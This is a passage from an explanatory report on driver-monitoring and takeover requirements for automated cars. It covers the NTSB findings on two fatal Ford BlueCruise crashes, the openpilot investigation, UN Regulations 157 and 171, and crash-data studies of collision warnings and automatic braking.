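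The comparison with manual driving also has a weakness, because people may switch on Pilot Assist when they already want to pick up their phone. In that case, the automation is not the only cause of the distraction. This matters less for safety than for explaining the distraction, since either way drivers who are supposed to be supervising are looking at something else despite the reminders.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

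Early in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise's hands-free mode crashed into stationary cars at night, eight days apart. The NTSB published its findings on both crashes in March 2026.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h (70 mph) | 72 km/h (45 mph), in roadworks |
| People killed | The driver of the stationary car | The drivers of two stationary cars |
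| Attention reminders with a chime | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Collision warning | Unknown, as the car lost the record | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds, and may not have sounded |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |
| The monitor's rating of the driver in the last five seconds | Attentive | Attentive |

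The cars had little ability to avoid a crash on their own. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges. Ford did not mention this in the owner's manual. Emergency braking could in theory respond at any speed, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect such systems to recognise a stationary car at motorway speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale where emergency braking required five. Avoiding a crash therefore depended mainly on the drivers, and the monitor was supposed to keep them watching the road.

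### How a glance reset the timer

The San Antonio driver had bought the car new and driven it for almost 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda in the middle lane had been visible for about 12 seconds when he hit it.

The second reminder came eight seconds before impact, when the car was about 267 metres from the Honda and a collision warning would have been useful. Braking to a stop from 120 km/h at 8 metres per second squared takes the distance the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed, so the driver had almost six seconds to look up, understand what he saw and start braking. But the chime was the same one he had heard 21 seconds earlier, and it gave no information about the Honda. The reminders did not escalate further, so the camera must have detected him looking up. By five seconds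 before impact he was looking at the screen again.

The car's record of where he looked then runs:

- screen for 1.4 seconds, road for 0.4
- screen for 1.6 seconds, road for 0.4
- screen for 1.0 second, road for 0.2, impact

The driver spent one second in five looking at the road, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Ford's timer counted only continuous time looking away from the road, and it reset whenever the camera detected a forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds. None of his looks at the screen came near the five-second limit. At the extreme, the rule would accept a driver who watched the road for 0.2 seconds out of every 5.2, or about 4% of the time.

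A glance that short is rarely enough to notice something unexpected. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people watched brief clips of driving, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the hazards that were sudden and obvious. A stationary car is even harder to notice, because a driver has to see its image grow before he can tell that it is not moving. How long the driver has been looking away also matters. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. After looks of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

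The first of the driver's last three glances at the road ended 3.2 seconds before impact. To stop in time, he would have had to brake within 1.1 seconds of the end of that glance, about half the average takeover time in experiments on urgent takeovers. The other two glances came too late for him to stop, though he might still have swerved or reduced the force of the crash.

The driver's known glances away add up to at least 14 seconds. The NTSB places them in the last 30 seconds, but the first reminder came after he had looked away for at least five seconds, so the period is closer to 34 seconds. Either way, the total would have been alarming, although no single glance in the last five seconds would have been.

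### Why the camera mistook a phone for the road

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone. The system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. Its camera sat on the steering column facing the driver, so it could measure the angle of his eyes but could not see anything between the wheel and the windscreen. It therefore could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. When he looked just below the windscreen instead, the system correctly classed him as looking away.

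The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering a reminder, but it does not prove that she did, because neither the NTSB nor the police could examine the contents of her phone. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver to be impaired. A drunk driver may look straight at a stationary car and not respond, and even a perfect gaze camera would classify that driver as attentive.

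She also had less time than the San Antonio driver. Because the road curved, the stationary cars would have come into view about five seconds before impact, and she would have needed two of those seconds to brake. Another car swerved around them just ahead of her and may have blocked her view for longer. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had almost eight seconds to see the cars and would have needed a much shorter distance to stop.

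The NTSB named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and linked it to overreliance on the automation. It asked Ford to make its monitors add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and repeat reminders at shorter intervals. It also wants the US government to require the same of all new cars with Level 2 systems.

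### The openpilot investigation

The same kind of crash has now prompted an investigation of a system that owners install themselves. Comma.ai sells a $999 device that fits behind the windscreen and runs openpilot, software that can steer and control speed in more than 350 car models. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary investigation on 21 September 2026 after five crashes. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that 11 other people were injured. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that over 30,000 vehicles have the device.

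NHTSA is concerned that openpilot may not adequately detect stopped or slow vehicles in its lane, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026). In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in a motorway lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota.

Openpilot has a camera that checks the driver for distraction and fatigue, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸：5起事故致3死，Comma.ai遭美国联邦调查* (2026). Nothing published so far establishes what the monitor detected before the crashes or whether any reminder sounded, so they can't yet be counted as further failures of camera monitoring. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. Such versions bypass some of the official software's safety limits, 快科技 reports, so a crash with one of them is weak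 evidence about the official product.

In early October the investigation had reached no conclusion. 杜咏芳 (2026) points out in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* that a device switched on at the time of a crash was not necessarily driving. The regulator therefore still has to establish whether the driver or the device was in control, and whether the driver had any warning.

### Do better cameras solve the problem?

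Stricter monitors than Ford's are technically possible. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, has criteria that address each of the weaknesses in the two crashes:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Reminder after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
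| What resets the count of short looks | No such count, and 0.2 seconds resets the main timer | 2 seconds of looking at the road |
| Phone near the top of the wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | The system must detect phone use there |

It is less certain that these criteria would have prevented the San Antonio crash. A three-second limit would have triggered the second reminder at least two seconds earlier, but the driver already had enough time to react after the one he got. His short looks away from the road might have added up to 10 seconds by then, which would have triggered an extra warning. But if he had watched the road for two seconds since the first reminder, the count would have restarted, and the extra warning might have come too late or not at all.

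The longer reset looks more promising, if a car applied it to every reminder. If the chime eight seconds before impact had continued until the driver watched the road for two full seconds, he would have had to face the Honda for much longer than the 0.2 seconds that was enough for Ford's system. Otherwise, the car would have moved on to vibration and then braked by itself. Two seconds would at least give a driver time to see that the car ahead is not moving, though some of Victor's drivers watched an obstacle for longer than that and still hit it.

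Euro NCAP's criteria describe what a monitor must detect in a test, so a car can pass without evidence that its owners pay more attention or crash less. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports also rate Level 2 systems, and both had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals. The NTSB regards Ford's use of a camera as an improvement on measuring steering force alone. That judgement about the sensors is reasonable, and the two crashes do not contradict it, because investigators never hear about the crashes that a reminder prevented.

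Official crash records can't yet show whether cameras work better, because the totals reflect differences in reporting more than differences in driver monitoring. US manufacturers have had to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems since 2021. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Part of that gap comes from how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data the cars sent automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month.

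Driver monitoring also has to improve as the automation does. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and others in which newer systems, which steered for longer without interruption, led drivers to multitask considerably more than older systems from the same manufacturer did. Some engineers have instead tried steering assistance that holds the lane less precisely and yields easily to the driver's hands. Drivers can feel that they need to help steer, so they stay more involved. This doesn't work when the driver's hands are off the wheel, however, and manufacturers sell hands-free driving as the more advanced product.

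## What do regulations require of warnings and handovers?

The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring, so no US rule stopped Ford from selling a monitor that a 0.2-second glance could reset. Many other countries apply United Nations vehicle regulations, which do set limits. Under those regulations, an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, and countries that apply them recognise one another's approvals. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator acts afterwards. China writes its own standards.

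### Conditional automation: Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. It first took effect in January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties to it. The original version limited self-driving to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves during a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

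The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one when:

- it is approaching a limit it knew about in advance, such as its motorway exit
- it detects an unplanned limit, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings
- it detects a fault that keeps it from meeting the regulation
- the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt
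- the driver no longer seems able to take over
- the driver presses a pedal or switches on an indicator, beyond what could be an accident

From then on, the sequence is:

| Time after the request starts | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, switch off any film on its built-in screens, and keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Strengthen the alert and add a physical cue, such as a vibration |
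| From 10 seconds | Begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and slow to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared |

Ten seconds is the earliest the manoeuvre may normally begin, and the regulation sets no latest time. For a planned limit, however, the car has to issue the request early enough to come to a stop before it gets there. That implies a minimum time budget of

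10 + *v*/2*a*

seconds, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 metres per second squared, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the limit, or 14.5 seconds at full speed. At 60 km/h the minimum is 12.1 seconds.

For an unplanned limit, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than ten seconds away. The car must then deal with the hazard itself. It must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it is allowed to drive. If avoiding a collision takes more than 5 metres per second squared of braking, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, held back the brakes when a situation needed more than 7 metres per second squared.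 Under Regulation 157, the driver is therefore not the main protection against a crash during the ten seconds.

The exception is a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The car may then begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately, and it may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. The failure of a single sensor does not normally count as severe, so the car must be able to keep driving when one fails.

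The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car must have detected at least two different signs of this, such as eye blinks and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it gives a warning, then issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could sleep for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop. The car is responsible for watching the road during that time, whereas the same delay would be alarming in a Level 2 car.

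Before the car ends its request and hands over control, it must confirm that the driver is holding the wheel and, from gaze or head direction, that the driver is attentive. The attention check addresses a problem seen on Pipkorn's test track, where some drivers put their hands on the wheel before looking at the road. It can confirm that a driver is looking at the traffic, but not that the driver understands it. A driver can still take over by steering, or by using a pedal while holding the wheel, though the steering force needed must depend partly on whether the driver seems attentive.

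According to the regulation's introduction, the handover rules are meant to transfer the driving safely and to stop the car if the driver does not respond. The introduction gives no reason for choosing four seconds or ten.

### Partial automation: Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations, 2024) covers Level 2 systems, although some older ones are approved under a different regulation. It took effect in September 2024, and amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

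The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to be watching the road already, so Regulation 171 concentrates on attention reminders. The car must monitor both the hands and the eyes. The amended text from the United Nations (2025) sets these latest times for a driver who looks away and does not look back, at speeds above 10 km/h:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
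|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Strengthen the request, with sound, vibration or both | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering immediately | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a stop | 650 m |

The limits for hands are looser. The first request must come after five seconds with both hands off the wheel, or ten if the car can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. The car must strengthen the request within another ten seconds and begin to stop within ten more. Manufacturers must also design the system so that drivers cannot satisfy it with a tap on the wheel, which was enough to satisfy the steering-force sensor in the Tesla study.

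On motorways, at up to 130 km/h, the car may drop the hands-on requests. It must then ask the driver to take the wheel at least five seconds before it reaches a foreseeable limit. If it detects the limit later than that, it must usually tell the driver to take over at once. The manufacturer has to show the approval authority that drivers can control these late handovers, but the regulation sets no minimum warning time for them.

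If the driver never responds, the system brings the car to a controlled stop. A car that can change lanes with the driver's confirmation must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when that is safe. Under the 2024 text, a driver who lets the car reach this stage more than once must lose the use of the system until the car is next started.

Regulation 171's wording on collisions is much weaker than Regulation 157's. A Level 3 car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle, while a Level 2 car that detects a collision risk must "aim to avoid or mitigate" it. According to its introduction, Regulation 171 uses "aim to" for things a system cannot always achieve. Manufacturers must document any limit that the car cannot detect and justify why this is safe, but in practice the driver has to compensate for these limits.

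### The 0.2-second glance

The regulation requires a driver to look at the road for at least 200 milliseconds before the car can count them as attentive again, the same length of time that reset Ford's timer in San Antonio. The glance must also be long enough for the situation, and the manufacturer decides how long that is and explains it to the authority. The manufacturer must have some way of responding to repeated short looks away.

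The 2025 amendments added a more specific rule. If a driver looks up after a request to look at the road, but then looks away again for at least one second within the next two seconds, the system must immediately repeat the request.

This could have helped in San Antonio, where the driver looked up after a chime eight seconds before impact but was looking at the screen again by five seconds before impact. If he looked at the road only briefly, the rule would have triggered a new request at least four seconds before impact. He needed to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact, so he would have had about 1.9 seconds to respond, slightly less than the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers. He would have had longer if he returned to the screen earlier. But if he watched the road for more than a second before looking away, the rule might not have applied.

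The five-second limit for a single look away is hard to defend as a measure of safe driving. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, which found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves. A Level 2 car removes part of the danger by keeping its lane, but it can still hit a stationary car that its software fails to recognise.

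In its introduction, the UN says it wants monitoring because it expects drivers to trust a better system more and supervise it less, which is close to Bainbridge's argument. It acknowledges that monitors can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly tell whether a driver is paying attention. The introduction does not explain the choice of five seconds. Some compromise is reasonable, because a shorter limit would produce more needless reminders, for example when a driver is looking for a road sign, but the UN should publish its evidence for choosing five seconds.

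### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the driver must supervise, under Regulation 171. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported in early September that an EU-wide vote was expected in October.

The Dutch authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, on the grounds that it contained commercial secrets. This is a bigger problem under Regulation 171 than it would be under a rule with fixed numbers, because the manufacturer proposes how long a glance must last, which parts of the driver's view count as relevant to driving, and how the car responds to repeated looks away. Outsiders cannot use the sealed review to learn what the authority accepted on these points, or compare it with what Ford's system allowed.

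The two crashes in Popa's article illustrate a risk of stopping the car. In October 2025, two 2020 Tesla Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to the US regulator that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but it blacked out the description of what happened. The cars may have stopped because the drivers ignored reminders, or for some unrelated reason.

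Both UN regulations allow a car to stop in its own lane if it cannot safely reach a better place. Stopping this way is usually better than driving on with an unconscious driver, but on a fast road at night the stopped car becomes the same hazard that the two Fords hit.

### More hands-free driving is on the way

The UN has adopted further amendments to Regulation 171 and a new regulation on automated driving systems, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have six months to object to the amendments, so these cannot take effect before the end of December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to respond to the new regulation, provisionally numbered 185, which fails only if more than a fifth of them object. Regulation 157 remains the UN's rule for Level 3 cars until at least the end of January 2027.

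The amendments to Regulation 171 will let Level 2 cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must keep them on elsewhere, including in towns.

ETSC objects that more capable systems make drivers less attentive, and that drivers who are looking ahead may not be ready to act. The experiments in Gothenburg support the second point, since some drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it. In the UN working party, Norway welcomed improvements to driver monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. The working party sent the amendments forward anyway. By May 2026 its task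 force was asking for guidance on a further category, "highway-like" roads, according to a later record on the same site.

Norway is right about the trend. A Level 2 car that steers and overtakes without the driver's hands on the wheel feels much like a Level 3 car to the person in it. But the law requires a Level 3 car to handle hazards for at least ten seconds after issuing a takeover request, while a Level 2 driver may have to respond at once.

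UN rules apply to cars sold in the EU only after the EU brings them into its own approval law. The European Commission has drafted changes to its vehicle safety law that add references to Level 2 systems and to a separate distraction warning. ETSC wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. Europe checks cars more thoroughly than the US does before they go on sale, but no central European authority collects crash reports afterwards.

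### What binds manufacturers in the United States

US regulations require three things of carmakers. They must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, recall cars with safety defects, and, from September 2029, build new cars to meet Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking and a collision warning. None of these requirements limits how long a Level 2 driver may look away or specifies how much notice a Level 3 car must give.

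The NTSB concluded that the new braking standard's performance requirements cover situations like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The standard will not change the millions of cars already on the road.

The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot make rules. Its recommendations of March 2026 would, if adopted, fill several gaps:

| To whom | What the NTSB wants |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do |
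| NHTSA | A requirement for driver monitoring that can keep disengagement and misuse to a minimum |
| NHTSA | Requirements for Level 2 cars to record alerts and faults, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes |
| Ford | Better driver monitoring |
| Ford | Automatic emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and tighter limits on speeding |

The NTSB also proposed maximum speeds for these systems. Drivers could use BlueCruise hands-free at 75 mph, a speed at which Ford did not expect the car to brake for a stationary vehicle in the dark. A limit based on the weakest part of the system would have forced Ford to lower that speed or improve the car's sensors. But the NTSB asked for the limit in guidelines, which a manufacturer could ignore.

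Regulation 171 already covers some of the other points. A Level 2 car must have automatic emergency braking, and its driving assistance can be active only while that braking is working. BlueCruise let drivers turn emergency braking off. Ford also let drivers set the car to cruise at up to 20 mph above the posted limit. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 bans any such standing offset and requires the car to lower its set speed when it detects a lower limit. In the Philadelphia roadworks, where the limit fell from 55 mph to 45, the requirement to lower the set speed could have slowed the car if it had detected the sign, although a driver could have raised the speed again.

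The US has no standard on driver monitoring, perhaps partly because the law requires standards to be objective. The NTSB notes that NHTSA is still working on objective, repeatable ways to test whether monitoring prevents distraction. That is difficult, but the UN's five-second limit and Euro NCAP's three-second limit show that a regulator can at least test when a warning appears. NHTSA has also missed Congress's deadline for a rule on technology to detect drunk drivers. The NTSB repeated its call for such a rule, which is directly relevant to the Philadelphia crash.

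### China's standard starts in 2027

Chinese regulators call Level 2 systems "combined driver assistance". The government's September 2024 guidelines, which include the ten-second notice period, are advisory. As of late 2026, manufacturers know what the mandatory safety standard will require, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Its September 2025 draft included the roadworks test.

The roadworks test could help drivers more than the ten-second notice period. A required notice period cannot fix late detection, the apparent problem in the Xiaomi crash, unless the car must also slow down, use map data or stay off roads where its sensors cannot detect obstacles far enough ahead. A test with a real obstruction shows whether the manufacturer has solved the problem by any of these means.

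### Stricter tests from safety raters

Euro NCAP and IIHS cannot keep a car off the market, but a poor rating may reduce its sales. The NTSB describes both organisations' monitoring tests as more stringent and cites them as evidence that the US could set a standard.

Euro NCAP's criteria, described earlier, are stricter than Regulation 171 on the points that mattered in the Ford crashes. For example, their first warning comes two seconds sooner, and a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres in that time.

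IIHS rates the safeguards around Level 2 systems, including whether the system monitors both the driver's eyes and hands, how its alerts escalate, and whether a driver can use it unbelted or with emergency braking switched off. Its first ratings, in March 2024, put 11 of 14 systems at "poor" and none at "good". Only Lexus's Teammate system reached "acceptable". The results show how little manufacturers had done when no rule required these safeguards, but the ratings don't measure how many crashes better safeguards prevent.

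### Do the required times fit real drivers?

Körber's experiment gives a rough test of these limits. On the earlier log-normal estimate, the share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is

1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is 1.114 and σ is 0.415. For drivers holding a phone, stretching all the times in proportion to the longer average raises μ to 1.451.

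| Rule | Time allowed | Undistracted young drivers who need longer | The same drivers holding a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157: alert must grow stronger | 4 s | 26% | 56% |
| Regulation 157: earliest minimal-risk manoeuvre | 10 s | 0.2% | 2% |
| Regulation 171: hands-free driving, limit foreseen | 5 s | 12% | 35% |
| Regulation 171: hands-free driving, limit not foreseen | No minimum | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
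| China's 2024 guidelines (advisory) | 10 s | 0.2% | 2% |
| US federal rules | None | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |

Ten seconds is enough for nearly everyone in this sample to make a first input. It is too short for very slow drivers, such as one who is asleep or the one in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator who took 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation 157 the car stops itself in these cases, so the limit does not have to suit every driver. The four-second step also looks sensible, because about a quarter of undistracted drivers, and more than half of drivers with a phone, would not have responded to the first alert by then.

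The five seconds in Regulation 171 are harder to judge. The estimate comes from people who were free to look away from the road, while a hands-free Level 2 driver should be watching it and may respond sooner. Many limits, such as the end of a permitted stretch, only require the driver to take the wheel and carry on. But if the limit is a blocked lane and the car is doing 130 km/h, braking at 8 metres per second squared uses 2.3 of the five seconds, leaving the driver 2.7 seconds to respond. About 60% of the drivers in Körber's study would need longer.

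Drivers have the least protection when their car detects its limit late or not at all. A Level 2 driver can look at a phone for 4.9 seconds without the car having to warn them, and at 130 km/h the car travels 177 metres in that time. If a stationary car comes into view during those seconds and the software does not recognise it, no takeover request will sound, and the first attention reminder may come too late for the driver to stop.

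## How much does an alert add when the car can brake or stop itself?

Carmakers have sold collision warnings both with and without automatic emergency braking, so researchers can compare the two on real roads. These studies cover all driving, most of it probably manual, so researchers can learn little from them about takeover requests. They are still the best evidence of what a warning achieves when the driver has to brake.

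### Warning alone and warning with braking

An early comparison comes from Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, who used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014. The changes are relative to similar cars without the system:

| | Warning alone | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
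| Hitting the vehicle ahead, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Being hit from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

The low-speed system worked only up to 19 mph (31 km/h) and braked without alerting the driver first, yet it did better than a warning alone. That result is less certain than the other two because it includes Volvos that had the system as standard, which Cicchino had to compare with other makers' luxury cars rather than with the same model without it.

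Larger studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, linked 47 million vehicles to police reports from 13 states. Cars with a warning alone had 16% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and cars with a warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%.

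Of every 100 such crashes, 84 would still happen with a warning alone, and 51 with a warning and automatic braking. Braking therefore prevents about 39% of the crashes that remain when a car only warns its driver, or about 32% on Cicchino's figures.

It is harder to measure how much a warning adds to a car that already brakes. In Cicchino's study, 57 of every 100 crashes still happened with the low-speed braking system, compared with 50 with the full system, which also had a warning. But the full system braked at higher speeds too, so the warning cannot account for all of the difference. The newer PARTS studies cannot isolate the warning's effect, because every car in them with automatic braking also had a warning. Some drivers will have heard the warning and braked before the car did, but the crash records do not show how many.

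Lane departure systems show a similar pattern with smaller effects. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found no clear reduction in single-car road-departure crashes for cars that only warned the driver (an estimated 2% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1% to 5%). Cars that also nudged the steering had 5% fewer of those crashes.

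Warnings are still worth having where automatic braking is unavailable. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, a study of heavy trucks on US motorways, concluded that both warnings and automatic braking are effective and noted that owners can add some warning systems to existing trucks.

### How the studies compare cars

A simple count of crashes would be misleading, because some cars cover more miles than others. PARTS gets round this by using cars that somebody else hit from behind as a measure of how much each group is on the road. If automatic braking works, cars that have it should hit others less often relative to how often others hit them:

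reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with braking) / (striking / struck, without braking)

With the counts from the 2025 study, this gives

1 − (115,248 / 364,432) / (467,649 / 618,350) ≈ 58%

PARTS reports 49% because it also adjusts for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the age of the car. New cars crash less for other reasons too, and almost all of them have automatic braking, so an unadjusted figure for braking would include the effects of those other improvements.

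The method controls for mileage but not driving style. Drivers who pay extra for a safety system may also keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which would make the system look more effective than it is. The researchers also know only whether a car had the system when it left the factory, so they count drivers who switched it off as having it, which makes the system look less effective than it is.

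The choice of comparison may also explain why Cicchino's estimate for warnings alone (27%) is much higher than the one from PARTS (16%). She counted crashes per insured vehicle. Her cars with warnings also had 13% fewer crashes in which they were hit from behind, perhaps because their owners were more careful or drove less. Putting her figures into the PARTS formula gives 1 − 0.73/0.87, or 16%. Such a close match is partly luck, since the two studies cover different cars and years, but it suggests the lower figure is safer to use.

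### Partial automation has no clear safety record of its own

Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking as well, so a low crash rate is not evidence that supervision works. For example, according to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with the Level 2 system ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with only a warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer, so most of the reduction came without partial automation.

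The rest of the benefit is also doubtful. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared Rogues with ProPILOT Assist against Rogues that had the ordinary crash avoidance features:

| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Leaving the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

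The gap in crash rates was wider on slow roads, where people seldom use ProPILOT Assist, than on motorways, where they use it most, which suggests that the system may not have been what prevented the crashes. The cars with ProPILOT Assist also tended to have better headlights, and on motorways after dark they had 43% fewer lane departure crashes. In the same study, BMWs with partial automation did not have a significantly lower crash rate than those with lane departure prevention alone.

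The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, had earlier concluded in a bulletin based on its insurance data that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, though it could not identify how. HLDI later found that Rogues with a warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but it found no additional benefit from ProPILOT Assist. IIHS's president now calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

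That conclusion is fair for these cars, but it does not show that partial automation causes crashes. The cars were between five and 11 years old in 2024, and neither organisation knew whether the system was on when a car crashed. A better study would compare the same cars on the same roads with partial automation on and off. Even then, a benefit might come from the longer following distances that adaptive cruise control keeps rather than from the driver's supervision. Measuring the benefit of supervision would mean counting only the hazards that the car would have hit if the driver had not stepped in.

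### Braking while the alert sounds

A car can start to slow down as the alert sounds, which gives the driver more time to respond, and brake harder if she does not.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a stationary vehicle 83 metres ahead, which it would reach in three seconds. The driver takes 2.25 seconds to respond, the average for urgent takeovers, and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

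| What the car does as the alert sounds | If the driver responds | If she never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | It hits the vehicle at 75 km/h | It hits at 100 km/h |
| Brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared | It stops just under a metre short | It hits at 59 km/h |
| Brakes fully, at 8 metres per second squared | It stops 35 metres short | It stops 35 metres short |

The alert adds nothing in the last row, because the car has already done everything the driver could do by braking. It makes the most difference in the middle row, where it turns a serious crash into a near miss.

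Gentle braking suits a hazard the software is unsure about. One second of it slows the car by about 11 km/h, which following drivers can usually cope with if the hazard turns out to be a shadow. The alert then lets the driver judge the hazard too, and brake harder or press the accelerator.

Automatic braking also costs money. In one HLDI comparison, claims for damage to the insured car were about 10% more expensive when the car had driver assistance sensors, according to IIHS's *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs*. With that increase, the total cost of claims falls only if they become more than about 9% less frequent (1/1.10 ≈ 0.91). IIHS finds that drivers save money on balance.

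HLDI compared six bundles of crash avoidance features on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the benefits grew as Mazda added and updated features. Claims fell by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles* (2026). The average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors cost more to replace and partly because the systems had prevented many of the cheap, low-speed crashes. The bundles combined warnings with active systems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the alerts.

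### When automatic braking fails or misfires

A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, whether or not it had a good reason to brake. In Cicchino's 2017 study, cars with a warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often. Suppose that, without either system, a group of cars would hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. A warning alone would reduce the total from 200 to 160, while a warning with automatic braking would reduce it only to 170. On those figures, adding automatic braking to the warning would make rear-end crashes slightly more common for the car's owner, though crashes with injuries may have followed a different pattern.

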